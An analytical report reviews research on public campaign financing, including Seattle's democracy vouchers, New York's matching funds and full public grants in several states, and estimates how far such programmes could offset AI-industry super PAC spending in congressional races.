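In 2017 more than twice as many people used vouchers as gave cash, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Early Results — and Next Steps — for Seattle's Democracy Voucher Program*, a summary of Heerwig and McCabe's research. McCabe and Heerwig's *Diversifying the Donor Pool* (2019) concluded that the programme had made donors more, though not fully, representative of the city. Their later book found that by 2021 nearly 10% of registered voters were giving to local campaigns. White, older and richer residents still used vouchers more than others did, but the gaps were smaller than for cash donations.

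Yorgason, a political scientist at Stanford, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Yorgason followed 146,626 people who stayed registered to vote in Seattle through nine city elections from 2005 to 2021, and could see who gave before vouchers existed and who began giving afterwards. The statistical model was:

yᵢₜ = β (voucher yearₜ × traitᵢ) + γᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ records whether person i gave in election t, γᵢ removes fixed differences between people, δₜ removes whatever affected everyone in a given election, and εᵢₜ is the remaining error. The coefficient β measures whether people with a certain trait, such as a high income, increased their giving more than others when vouchers were introduced.

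Under Seattle's voucher programme, giving rose more among some groups than others. White residents' chance of giving rose by 2.5 percentage points more than non-white residents', and Republicans' rose by 3.25 points less than other people's. The increase was 0.21 points larger for each step up the ten income groups. For every 100 new donors from the second-lowest income group in 2021, there were about 117 from the second-highest. People who voted often increased their giving more than people who rarely voted.

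The studies conflict largely because they compare different people. McCabe and Heerwig compared voucher users with cash donors in the same year. Yorgason objects that vouchers also change who gives cash. Suppose 100 people, 30 of them poor, gave cash before the programme. If those 30 switched to vouchers and the rest kept giving cash, voucher users would look much poorer than cash donors, although the same 100 people were giving. Yorgason found evidence of this switching among people who had given in 2015. Poorer donors were more likely to give again using only vouchers, and richer donors were more likely to give again using only cash.

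A group can also gain more percentage points while its share of donors falls. If giving rises from 1% to 6% in a poor group and from 3% to 10% in a rich one, the rich group gains more points, but its members go from being three times as likely to give to less than twice as likely, so the donor pool becomes more balanced. Yorgason addresses this by directly comparing the make-up of voucher users with that of the same year's cash donors. Voucher users were more representative only by income, and were about as representative or less so by race, age, party and voting history.

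Yorgason's evidence on who vouchers brought in is stronger because it follows the same people over time. Its weakness is that people continuously registered in Seattle for 16 years are more likely to be older, white and well off, though Yorgason found similar gaps among people outside this group. All the researchers agree that many more people gave and that privileged groups remained overrepresented.

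### Outreach and turnout

Poorer residents might have used vouchers less simply because they did not know about the programme. Surveys for the city in 2019 found that only about half of respondents knew of it. In *If We Build It, Only Some Will Come*, Henderson and Han tested outreach with an experiment before the 2017 election. Working with local advocacy groups, they randomly chose young voters and voters of colour to receive home visits, texts, emails and online advertisements about vouchers, while a control group received none.

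The outreach raised voucher use by 0.37 percentage points, or nearly 30%, from 1.26% in the control group. It worked best on people who already voted regularly. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, this is the most reliable causal result from Seattle, though it measures the effect of outreach in the programme's first year, not of the vouchers themselves. The city has since paid community groups $1.125 million to reach residents who seldom take part. According to Yorgason, new users in 2019 and 2021 still came mostly from overrepresented groups.

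The outreach had no effect on turnout overall, but it raised turnout among regular voters by 3.86 points. *Do Democracy Vouchers Help Democracy?* (Papich, 2023) estimates that the programme as a whole raised turnout by 4.9 points. According to *Can public financing for political campaigns affect voter participation?*, the paper uses King County registration, voting and donation records from 2009 to 2021. Papich's earlier paper found weaker evidence of a 1.7% rise in voter registration.

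The two turnout results are compatible, since everyone in Henderson and Han's experiment had vouchers. But a 4.9-point increase is surprisingly large. About 7.7% of voters used vouchers in 2019. If the whole increase came from voucher users, nearly two-thirds of them would otherwise have stayed at home, yet Yorgason shows that voucher users tend to be habitual voters. The increase could instead have come from campaigns knocking on more doors to collect vouchers, or from something particular to Seattle's elections in those years, such as the fight over Amazon's spending in 2019. The evidence for higher turnout is therefore much weaker than the evidence for more small donors.

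Grimes (2025) of the Sightline Institute, a think tank that supports the programme, notes that Seattle will start using ranked-choice voting in its primaries in 2027. The effect of vouchers will then be harder to isolate, because ranked-choice voting might also change who runs and who votes.

### Does it matter that vouchers are free?

The clearest advantage of vouchers over matching is that residents with no money to spare can still direct public funds to candidates. Seattle's programme lets them direct $100, whereas New York City's provides a match only if they donate their own money. This matters most for people on very low incomes.

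Free vouchers matter less for most other people, because New York City's match makes a gift of about $11 worth $100 to a candidate. For them, the practical difference between the two systems is $11 and the trouble of making a payment. Yorgason's results suggest that money is not the main obstacle, since people who took little part in politics remained less likely to give even when giving was free. Participation in the two cities is also similar. Moore reports that about 8% gave in New York City's 2021 elections, against nearly 10% in Seattle's.

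Vouchers also let existing donors who are not well off support a candidate with public money instead of their own. This doesn't add anyone to the donor pool, but it gives candidates a reason to visit neighbourhoods where few people write cheques.

### From Seattle to a congressional seat

A House district has about 760,000 people, roughly the population of Seattle, so the closest comparison is the race for mayor. Seattle's $900,000 limit for mayoral candidates is well below the cost of a typical winning House campaign. To raise $3 million from $25 vouchers alone, a House candidate would need 30,000 residents to give all four of their vouchers. Two candidates would need 60,000, but all of Seattle's candidates together received vouchers from fewer than 46,000 people in 2025. At Seattle's rate of use, vouchers could supply much of a House campaign's money but could not replace private fundraising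 for both nominees unless each voucher was worth more.

House candidates would also give up more by joining. In 2025, a Seattle candidate for mayor or the council could lose at most a few hundred dollars from one donor. A House candidate who accepted Seattle's $350 limit would lose $6,650 of an AI executive's maximum gift, and members who raise money nationally would lose many such gifts. They might decline to join, as Governor Hochul did in New York, and large donations to their campaigns would then not fall as Papich found they did in Seattle.

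Seattle is rich and heavily liberal, and its government publicises the programme in 20 languages. Voucher use could easily be lower in a poorer or more scattered district. But far more people pay attention to federal elections, and Henderson and Han point to research showing that outreach brings in people who vote less regularly when the stakes are higher, so a federal voucher might reach people whom Seattle's has missed. Results from a second city would help to settle this. Oakland's voters approved a similar programme in 2022, and the city expected to start it in 2026, but it is also a liberal West Coast city.

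The gap in voucher use between the parties may matter most in Congress. Seattle's elections are non-partisan and rarely include a viable Republican candidate, which could explain why Republicans there use so few vouchers. If Republicans were instead less willing to use public money, vouchers would give Democrats a funding advantage in closely divided districts, and Republican members would have a strong reason to oppose a federal programme. Seattle has too few competitive Republican candidates to show which explanation is right.

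## Whether publicly funded legislators act differently

Matching funds and vouchers bring in more small donors, but this changes AI laws only if the displaced donors were influencing legislators. Political scientists have looked for that influence by measuring what donors get for their contributions. They have also studied legislators in Arizona, Maine and Connecticut, where full grants let candidates campaign almost entirely without private donors.

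### What donors get

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so a legislator who votes as a donor wishes might have done so without the gift. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 House members, all from one party, to meet about a dozen of its local supporters to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters had given to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar members and randomly picked one office in each group to receive an email calling the visitors "active political donors". The other two received the same email, but with "concerned constituents" instead.

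Offices agreed to meet the donors about as often as the constituents (52% against 57%), but they sent more senior people to meet the donors. The member or the chief of staff met the donors in 8 of 64 offices (12.5%) and the constituents in 3 of 127 (2.4%). A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The emails did not say that the visitors had given to that particular member. Staff may have hoped for a future gift, wanted to keep the donors from helping an opponent, or taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group was serious. A full public grant would remove the first motive, because the member could not accept a gift. The member could still worry about donors helping an opponent, especially now that one donor can give millions to a super PAC.

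The experiment is much less informative about legislation. Only nine members, the same proportion of each group, signed on to the bill during the study, and Congress never voted on it.

In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how local governments in five states handled public records requests and found no sign that they favoured donors. But the law requires cities to answer such requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom to meet.

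There is less evidence that donations change votes. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, found that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy votes. In their own analysis, little of the link between contributions and votes remained once they controlled for lasting differences between legislators and between constituencies. They also argue that if donations bought policy, companies should give far more than they do, because government decisions are worth so much to them. They conclude that most giving is a way for individuals to take part in politics, and that people give more as their incomes rise.

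Kalla and Broockman reply that results like these can hide a real effect. An industry might give to undecided legislators and ignore its loyal supporters. Even if every gift won a vote, the legislators who received money would then support the industry no more often than those who did not. A legislator might also help a company in the hope of a first donation, and comparing legislators who received money with those who did not would miss that too.

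Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch instead studied what investors think a friendly politician is worth. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) describes how they matched nearly 150,000 corporate PAC donations to 18,744 congressional, gubernatorial and state legislative races between 1980 and 2010. In races within 5% of a tie, where luck largely decides the winner, they compared the share prices of companies that had backed the winner and companies that had backed the loser. The winner's backers gained 0.05% more, a difference small enough to be chance. A second test, using betting odds from 119 Senate races, also found no clear gain. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers rule out any average gain above 0.3% of a company's value.

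A gain within that upper limit could still be a good return. The median company was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle, so a gain of 0.3% would be $3 million, or 800 times what it gave. The method could also miss benefits that a whole industry shares. If Congress overrode state AI laws, a developer that had backed a losing candidate would gain as much as one that had backed a winner. Spenkuch adds that studying close races leaves out powerful members with safe seats, such as committee chairs, and that the study does not cover lobbying.

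*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found a very different result in close special elections to Congress. Companies that had backed the winner gained between 1.7% and 6.8% of their value relative to companies that had backed the loser. Special elections happen at odd times, so other political news is less likely to distort share prices, but they are also rare, which makes the estimate less reliable. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* supports the smaller estimate, because it found that major campaign finance rulings had no apparent effect on the share prices of companies that gave heavily.

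Companies may also give little because the law caps what they can give. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (*Spillovers from regulating corporate campaign contributions*, 2018) found that companies constrained by the caps on PAC gifts spend more on lobbying. An earlier version of the research, *Disguised Contributions to Political Campaigns*, estimated the extra lobbying at $549,000 per election cycle, more than 100 times the cap. The chief executives of these companies also gave more of their own money to the same candidates. If public financing ended PAC gifts, some of that money might move into lobbying.

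### The selection problem

Full grants offer the most direct test of what legislators do without private money, but candidates choose whether to accept them. Someone who distrusts large companies is more likely to refuse their donations and more likely to vote against them, whoever pays for the campaign. A simple comparison of publicly and privately funded legislators therefore combines the effect of the money with differences that existed already:

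E(y¹ | joined) − E(y⁰ | stayed out) = E(y¹ − y⁰ | joined) + [E(y⁰ | joined) − E(y⁰ | stayed out)]

Here y¹ is how a legislator votes after taking public money, y⁰ is how the same legislator would vote without it, and E is the average across the group. The left side is the gap researchers can see. The first term on the right is the effect of the money on those who took it. The bracketed term is the selection problem, which nobody can observe directly because it depends on how participants would have voted without the money.

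The kind of candidate who joins also changes over time. *Campaign Finance Reform* (2010), a review by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that participation in Maine's general elections rose from 33% of legislative candidates in 2000 to over 80% in 2006 and 2008. In Arizona it rose from 26% to 64% between 2000 and 2008. Joining was unusual in Maine's first election under the programme, but by 2008 few candidates still raised private money.

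Reformers may want to count some of the effect of selection. If public money helps candidates who distrust an industry win seats, it changes the legislature even if no individual legislator behaves differently. Studies that follow the same people before and after they take public money miss this effect, while studies of whole legislatures include it but cannot separate it from changes in individual behaviour.

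### Votes and polarisation

Most of the research places legislators on a left-right scale based on which colleagues they vote with. In *Does Public Election Funding Create More Extreme Legislators?*, Masket and Miller (2014) compared legislators in Arizona and Maine who first won office with public money to those who first won with private money, and found essentially no important difference on this scale. Earlier results from the same researchers, reported in The American Prospect (2012), had suggested a difference, with more extreme candidates using public money to get past the party donors who normally keep them out.

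Masket and Miller's comparison does not rule out selection effects. If extreme candidates were more likely to take public funding and the money then made them more moderate, the two effects could cancel out. But they would have to cancel out in two states, so it is more likely that the funding made little difference.

*Public funding of elections increases candidate polarization* (Hall, 2014) avoids the problem of individual choice by studying whole legislatures. It compares changes in Arizona, Connecticut, Maine, Minnesota and Wisconsin after they introduced public funding with changes in other states over the same period. The gap between Democrats and Republicans representing similar districts grew by 30%, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Hall's explanation, which is close to Barber's account of contribution limits, is that public funding removes the access-seeking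 groups that favour moderates. Contributions from these groups fell by more than $20,000 in the average race.

Hall's result is also the best evidence that public funding removes the kind of money that corporate PACs give. But the effect depends on how many candidates join, and Hall notes that participation in Arizona had fallen well below 40% by 2012. The design cannot rule out that the five states were changing for other reasons. Masket and Miller pointed out in a reply on Good Authority that Minnesota and Wisconsin gave candidates only part of the money they needed. Miller's research had found that partly funded candidates behaved just like privately funded ones.

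A short-lived programme in New Jersey came closer to an experiment. For the 2005 election, state party chairs picked two of the 40 legislative districts in which Assembly candidates could take public money, and in 2007 legislative leaders picked three more. Legislators still decided whether to take the money, but they did not choose which districts could offer it. Harden and Kirkland (2014), in *Do Campaign Donors Influence Polarization?*, analysed 1,058 committee votes and 1,438 floor votes cast between 2002 and 2010. For each legislator who took public money, they built a "synthetic" twin out of colleagues who had not:

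y*ₜ = w₁y₁ₜ + w₂y₂ₜ + … + wⱼyⱼₜ

The values y₁ₜ to yⱼₜ measure how far each colleague stood from the chamber's average in year t. The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Harden and Kirkland chose them so that, before public funding, the twin resembled the real legislator in voting record, seniority, past fundraising and district make-up, among other things. If the real legislator then moved away from the twin, public money could be the reason.

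In most cases the two moved together. Harden and Kirkland included committee votes because earlier research suggested that donors use their influence there, before the public is paying attention, but they found no consistent change in committee or on the floor. They then compared Arizona and Maine with synthetic versions built from states without public funding, and again found negligible effects on polarisation. However, only a few legislators took part in New Jersey, and a lobbyist who changed one clause would barely affect a score built from hundreds of votes.

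The newest major study, published by Mitchell Kilborn and Arjun Vishwanath in 2022, found that publicly funded legislators vote further from their districts' views, contrary to reformers' hopes. The study compared legislators' votes with surveys of their districts in Arizona, Connecticut and Maine, according to *Public Funding of U.S. Elections*, Fouirnaies's 2024 review for the University of Chicago. Kilborn and Vishwanath also followed the same legislators before and after they joined public funding programs, and found that they became more extreme.

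Following the same legislator over time controls for lasting differences, such as a lifelong dislike of corporate money, but not for changes that happen at the same time as the decision to join. For example, a legislator who expects a primary challenge from the party's hard-liners might take public money and start voting more strictly with the party in the same year.

These studies disagree about whether public funding makes legislators more extreme, partly because they measure different things. Harden and Kirkland used the distance between the two parties' median members, while Hall compared Democrats and Republicans from similar districts. None of the studies found that full grants made legislators more moderate. But a left-right scale is a poor measure of an industry's influence. If a legislator helps remove an audit requirement from an AI bill and then votes for the bill along with nearly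 everyone else, the legislator's score hardly changes.

### Fundraising time and competition

Full grants seem to save candidates time. In a 2003 survey of state legislative candidates by Peter Francia and Paul Herrnson, fully funded candidates spent 15 percentage points less of their time on fundraising than privately funded ones, while partly funded candidates saved no time, according to Fouirnaies. Miller found that candidates with full grants used the time to meet more voters. The survey relied on candidates' own accounts, and people who hate fundraising are presumably more likely to take a grant. Still, the rules forbid participants to raise more than small sums, so at least part of the difference must come from the grants. Since donors meet politicians at fundraising events, less fundraising probably means less contact with donors.

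Public funding also seems to bring in more candidates. Abigail Mancinelli compared all 99 state legislative chambers from 1976 to 2018, before and after states introduced or repealed public funding. This comparison does not depend on which candidates took the money. Fouirnaies reports that public funding attracted about 18 extra candidates in the average legislature, or one for every five seats, with larger effects for full grants.

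The evidence on who wins is less consistent. GAO found that winning margins narrowed in Maine and Arizona, but it could not attribute this to the programmes, and two other measures of competition did not change. Hall found that incumbents lost some of their advantage in money and votes. *Clean Elections and Competition* (Feldman, 2022), a student thesis, compared Connecticut's lower house with a synthetic version and found that the programme did not increase the share of incumbents who faced a challenger or the share of challengers who won.

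More electoral competition would weaken an industry's influence over a legislature if it unseated members who had worked closely with the industry for years. But their replacements would know less about the subject and might rely more on lobbyists to explain it.

### Lobbyists and industry-friendly votes

Only one study of full grants has compared legislators' votes with business lobbies' positions in any detail. *Meet the New Legislature, Same as the Old Legislature* (Farrell, Parnell and Sullivan, 2012), whose authors worked for an organisation that opposes public funding, examined 121 Connecticut legislators who took public money for their 2008 re-election campaigns. It compared how often they voted with five interest groups in the sessions immediately before and after that election.

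| Interest group | House, 2007–08 | House, 2009–10 | Senate, 2007–08 | Senate, 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and industry association | 38.1% | 64.7% | 39.1% | 59.1% |
| Towns and cities | 68.2% | 63.3% | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| Hospitals | 69.7% | 75.1% | 68.9% | 62.1% |
| Health insurers | 19.3% | 25.3% | 10.0% | 16.4% |
| AFL-CIO (trade unions) | 80.6% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 84.3% |

Support for the business association, the state's biggest spender on lobbying, rose by at least 20 points in each chamber. If donations had been buying votes for business, support should have fallen once legislators stopped taking them. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the programme did not reduce the influence of interest groups.

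The comparison cannot support that conclusion. It has no control group, and a deep recession began between the two sessions, which gave legislators good reason to help employers. The groups also took positions on different bills in each session. House Republicans' support for the unions fell from 31.9% to 9.2%, probably more because of the bills than because of campaign money. Legislators had approved the programme in 2005, so those serving in 2007 already knew that they could soon do without donors. The figures for health insurers contain an error, because the rate for the whole House is lower than the rate for either party. The study counts only floor votes, so it misses any bill that lobbyists killed in committee.

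Supporters of Connecticut's programme rely on examples. *Public Financing Makes Connecticut A National Model for Small-Dollar Donor Laws* (Stuart, 2020) reports that before the programme began, nearly half of the $9.3 million that candidates raised came from lobbyists, PACs and other organisations. Beth Rotman, who helped create the programme and later wrote a report on it for Common Cause, told the CT Mirror (2020) that public money had let legislators take on subjects that lobbyists had long kept off the agenda. For years, drinks distributors had kept tens of millions of dollars in unclaimed bottle deposits. Legislators ended this, and Rotman argues in her report that the money more than covered the cost of the programme's first ten years.

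The vote on bottle deposits resembles a vote on an AI bill more than most partisan votes do, because a few companies had a great deal to lose and few voters were paying attention. It is only one case, though, and the state badly needed revenue in the recession. States without public financing have also passed laws that powerful lobbies opposed, as California did when it regulated frontier AI.

GAO found no indication that people in Maine and Arizona thought interest groups had become less influential, although some of the candidates and interest group officials it interviewed said that campaign tactics had changed. Perceptions are a weak measure of influence, and the Institute for Free Speech (2011), which opposes public funding, points out that barely half of the people surveyed were at least "a little aware" of the programmes. Fouirnaies concludes that there is no good evidence on whether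 public funding changes policy, and that researchers cannot observe whether interest groups have undue influence on legislators.

### Whether AI bills are more open to donor influence

No one has measured whether donors have more influence over AI bills than over other legislation, so researchers can only infer an answer from how AI bills differ from the votes they have studied.

On abortion or taxes, legislators know what their party and their voters want, and a donor can do little to change their minds. They have less guidance on AI regulation, since the votes on the federal moratorium and the RAISE Act did not split along party lines. Voters say they want more regulation, but few have a view on whether a law's threshold should be based on a company's computing spending or its revenue. Legislators can change such a threshold without upsetting their party or losing votes, so if donations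 influence any legislation, they should influence AI legislation.

Influence over details like these starts before any public vote. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* notes that access matters most when members draft bills and amend them in committee. Kalla and Broockman's experiment tested this kind of access with a technical bill about a chemical. Members who had not yet signed on to the bill were more likely to give donors time with a senior person, who can get a clause changed. The studies that found no effect on votes are therefore weaker evidence about AI bills than about partisan ones.

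Other evidence suggests that public financing would have little effect. Harden and Kirkland repeated their analysis on different subsets of votes, in case public money affected only some kinds, and again found a negligible effect. AI donors also disagree about safety bills, so legislators can raise campaign money on either side. Attention to AI is growing quickly, which will make it riskier for legislators to do the industry quiet favours.

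AI bills are probably more open to donor influence than partisan issues are, but public financing would not reduce AI companies' access much, because members would still need their technical knowledge. It would do more for people who have neither money nor a lobbying firm. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, visitors described as ordinary constituents got a meeting as often as donors did, but almost never with anyone who could decide how the member would vote. If members no longer needed donors, a small safety group or a local researcher would have a better chance of reaching the member or the chief of staff.

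## How far public money can offset a super PAC

Public money could free a legislator from relying on AI executives' donations without removing the fear of a campaign like the $8.1 million one against Alex Bores. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts, while every matching programme caps its payouts, so matched funds will rarely equal the spending in a large attack. However, a candidate may be able to survive such an attack with less money.

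### What the first dollars buy

Early campaign money buys name recognition and later money buys less, which is why danieleth expected Public First to compete effectively with Leading the Future on a smaller budget. By the same reasoning, public funds that let candidates introduce themselves to voters pay for the most valuable part of a campaign, even if the other side then spends several times as much.

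Campaign money matters most in primaries. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on voters' choices in general elections. Most people vote for their party's candidate regardless of campaign messages. Those messages have more effect in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. AI groups have spent most of their money in primaries, so a public programme that covered only general elections would miss most of their attacks.

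The timing of public money also matters. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) randomly varied where and when about $2 million of advertising for Texas Governor Rick Perry ran in 2006. The advertisements moved voters strongly, but the effect mostly faded within a week or two. A super PAC can hold its money until the last two weeks of a race, so a candidate needs cash in reserve for those weeks. A programme that pays slowly, or pays early and then stops at a cap, may leave the candidate without any.

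Candidates also pay less for airtime. Federal law entitles them to a station's lowest rate for the same kind of slot during the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. Super PACs pay whatever the station charges, often twice as much or more. If a candidate spends a share b of public money P on broadcast advertising, and a super PAC pays q times as much for the same slot, then:

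equivalent super PAC spending = P × (1 − b + bq)

If a candidate spends half of the money on broadcast ads, for which super PACs pay double, $1 million of public money buys as much as $1.5 million of outside money. The discount does not cover mail or online advertising, and it is worth little in Manhattan, where television ads meant for the voters of one House district reach about 20 million people.

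### A match for Alex Bores

Candidates in New York's 12th District could not get public money, but their federal filings allow a rough estimate of what a 6-to-1 match would have paid. By the spring of 2026 Bores had raised $2.87 million, and 1,142 people had given him more than $200 each. Donors giving $200 or less supplied 3.2% of Micah Lasher's money, according to the campaign finance profile *Micah Charles Lasher*. If they supplied the same share of Bores's money, they had given him about $92,000.

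The table applies the $3.5 million cap from New York State's 6-to-1 programme for governor and compares the result with the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores.

| What the programme matches | Matchable donations | Public money | Share of $8.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only donors who gave $200 or less | $92,000 | $0.55 million | 7% |
| The first $200 from every donor | $320,000 | $1.92 million | 24% |
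| The first $200 from every donor in the district | $38,000 | $0.23 million | 3% |
| Enough donations to reach the cap | $583,000 | $3.5 million | 43% |

The 3.2% figure is the least reliable one here because Lasher raised 68% of his money in Manhattan, often from wealthy people, while Bores had a national following and probably more small donors. If small donors supplied about 12% of Bores's money, he would have reached the cap. Without a cap, he would have needed $1.35 million in matchable donations, or 6,750 people giving $200 each, to match all the attack spending.

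The third row shows how much depends on where donors live. Only 12% of Bores's money came from the district, according to City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026), and almost half came from California. New York State's programme would have matched none of the California money. The same rule applied to Bores's earlier campaign for the state Assembly. Its donation page, ActBlue's *Counting on you specifically, friend*, told supporters that the state would match gifts only from residents of the 73rd Assembly District.

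Diminishing returns make the public money somewhat more useful than its share of $8.1 million suggests. One simple way to represent them is to let the effect of x dollars grow with a logarithm:

effect = k × ln(1 + x/c)

Here c is the amount of spending at which returns start to fall noticeably, and k sets the scale and drops out of any comparison. Suppose c is $1 million and a dollar of attack does as much harm as a dollar of the candidate's own spending does good. With $2.87 million against $8.1 million, Bores is behind by 0.85 on this scale. A $1.92 million match cuts that to 0.45, closing 47% of the gap, compared with 37% in plain dollars. With c anywhere from $500,000 to $3 million, the 47% figure stays between 44% and 48%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the curve for this race, but it suggests that a match could undo a good part of an attack of this size while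 leaving the candidate well short.

Public First also spent roughly $15 million on Bores's behalf, by Stan's count. Including that spending cuts the effect of the same $1.92 million to about a quarter of what it was, because voters would already have seen plenty of advertising for him. The match would matter far more to a candidate whom one network attacked and the other ignored.

### If the opponents take public money too

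Any programme would have to offer the same terms to Bores's rivals. On the same assumptions, a match on the first $200 from each donor would have paid Lasher $1.77 million, only $150,000 less than Bores would have received. Jack Schlossberg would have got about $2 million, and George Conway, a lawyer who had raised more than any of the other three, about $2.2 million.

The match would therefore hardly have changed Bores's position relative to Lasher. It would have cost the public $7.9 million across the four campaigns, almost as much as Leading the Future spent, and only a quarter of that would have gone to Bores, the super PAC's target. The attack equalled 44% of the combined total of its own cost and what the four candidates had raised, and with the match that share would have fallen to 31%. Voters would have benefited somewhat from hearing more from the candidates themselves, but a super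 PAC that wants one candidate to lose doesn't have to outspend the whole field.

The race was also an extreme case, drawing about $23 million of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 congressional seats. Spending on the other 67 averaged a little over $800,000 each, counting both networks and money spent for and against candidates. The $1.92 million match for a candidate with Bores's donors would be more than twice that average. Many House candidates have fewer donors than Bores, but even half his match would exceed the average.

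A match could therefore remove much of the risk of opposing the industry for most members. A super PAC could respond by concentrating its money. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores, and members would not know whom it would target. They would still have some reason to be afraid, but less than if it could target 25 people instead of two or three. Rogelberg quotes Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress as saying it is "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon".

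### New York City's 2025 mayoral race

In New York City's Democratic primary for mayor in June 2025, Zohran Mamdani, a state Assembly member whom few voters knew at the start, ran with public matching funds and a spending limit of $7.9 million. Fix the City, a super PAC supporting the former governor Andrew Cuomo, raised about $25 million, including $8.3 million from Michael Bloomberg and $1 million from the delivery company DoorDash. Mamdani won 56% to 44% in the final round of the ranked-choice count.

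The city matched the first $250 from each resident at 8 to 1 and would pay a candidate for mayor up to about $7.05 million for the primary. A candidate could reach that maximum with $881,000 in matchable donations, or $250 each from 3,525 residents. Mamdani had raised enough by late March, three months before the vote, and asked supporters to stop giving and knock on doors instead. Most of Fix the City's advertising came later. By then he had enough money to introduce himself to voters, which is the minimum that public financing is meant to provide.

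Other factors also helped Mamdani. Cuomo had resigned as governor in 2021 after the state attorney general found that he had sexually harassed women, and many Democrats had already formed an opinion of him. Ranked-choice voting let Mamdani and Brad Lander, the city comptroller, each ask their supporters to rank the other as well. Mamdani's videos reached millions of people at no cost. Cuomo also took matching funds, but the city's campaign finance board withheld $622,056 over suspected coordination with Fix the City. The race shows that a well-funded candidate can beat an opponent whose allies spend about three times as much, but not how often an ordinary candidate would do so.

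Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) reports that independent groups spent $46 million on the city's 2025 primaries, which included council and borough races. Their preferred candidate lost in most of the competitive races where they invested heavily. Citizens Union, a good-government group that supports the matching programme, concludes that candidates with small donors and public money defeated big money. But super PACs often spend most on candidates who are in trouble, and those candidates would usually lose even if the spending helped them. The win rate is therefore weak evidence of the spending's effect.

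Super PAC spending per resident was also lower in the city race than in the House race. Fix the City's $25 million was about $3 for each of the city's 8.5 million residents, while Leading the Future spent almost $11 per district resident against Bores. If returns fall as quickly as the logarithm implies, much of that extra money had little effect. But a House candidate could still face a level of advertising that no publicly funded candidate in New York City has yet faced.

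### Amazon in Seattle, 2019

Seattle offers the closest parallel to an AI company trying to choose its regulators. In 2018 the City Council passed a tax on large employers, then repealed it within a month under pressure from Amazon and other businesses. All seven district seats were up for election the next year. Amazon gave about $1.45 million to the political committee of the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, $1.05 million of it three weeks before the vote. A district candidate who used vouchers could spend no more than $150,000 in the whole election unless the city's elections commission lifted the limit.

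The chamber backed seven candidates, and only two won. In July 2020 the new council voted 7 to 2 for a payroll tax on large employers, much bigger than the one the previous council had repealed. The two members the chamber had backed, Debora Juarez and Alex Pedersen, cast the only votes against it. By then the pandemic had opened a hole in the city's budget, which made a new tax easier to pass. Still, this is a rare case in which a company spent heavily to shape a legislature whose members had mostly campaigned with public money, and then lost the vote it cared about.

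Vouchers don't explain the whole result. Kshama Sawant, the best-known winner and a socialist who had led the campaign for the original tax, stayed out of the voucher programme and paid for her campaign with private donations from across the country. Unions also spent heavily on the other side, as Public First did for Bores. The $1.05 million gift itself became an issue. Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, both then running for president, condemned it, and candidates the chamber had endorsed had to answer for it.

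Business groups did much better in Seattle's 2023 council elections, with the same vouchers in place. The more business-friendly candidates won five of the seven seats, and the outside groups supporting them spent far less than in 2019. Public opinion had shifted, especially on crime and policing. Vouchers let candidates on both sides run a proper campaign, and after that the result depended mostly on what voters wanted. That helps AI regulation, which most voters support, but only to the extent that they think about AI when they choose a representative.

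### Whether blocked money goes elsewhere

The standard objection to this kind of reform comes from two law professors, Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan. *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999) compares political money to water, which always finds somewhere to go. If the law limits what people can give to candidates, those who want something from government will give to independent groups instead. This may leave things worse than before, because candidates lose control of their campaigns to groups that, unlike them, don't have to answer to voters.

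The argument applies more to contribution limits than to public money. Matching funds and vouchers add money without blocking private giving, but most programmes also lower contribution limits, which does block some of it. In Seattle, donations above $250 fell by 63%, and some of those donors may have turned to independent groups.

The amounts at stake are small for the AI industry. If a federal programme blocked $7,000 gifts to candidates from 1,000 AI executives and investors, and all of them gave the money to super PACs instead, outside spending would rise by $7 million, or about 9% of what AI groups spent on congressional races in 2026. The most important donors have already moved their money to super PACs. No limit on gifts to candidates could have stopped Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz from each giving $25 million to Leading the Future.

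Evidence on whether outside spending rises after public financing begins consists mostly of totals from one election to the next. They show outside spending following the stakes of the election:

- New York City had a 6-to-1 match in both 2013 and 2017. Independent groups spent nearly $16 million in 2013, when the mayor's office was open, and very little in 2017, when Bill de Blasio was heading for an easy re-election. They spent more than $30 million in 2021, with the office open again and a match of up to 8 to 1.
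- In Seattle they spent more than $4 million on the council in 2019, several times as much as in 2015, before vouchers. The total then fell in 2023 although the vouchers stayed.
- New York State's record super PAC spending in 2026 came in the second election with matching for legislators. But the total included a race for governor, and super PACs were growing in states without matching too.

Outside spending collapsed in New York City in 2017 and fell in Seattle in 2023, which suggests that public financing was not driving the increases. But a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed amid such large swings. To detect one, researchers would need to compare outside spending on similar offices in places with and without public financing, as Griffith and Noonen did with direct contributions to Seattle candidates.

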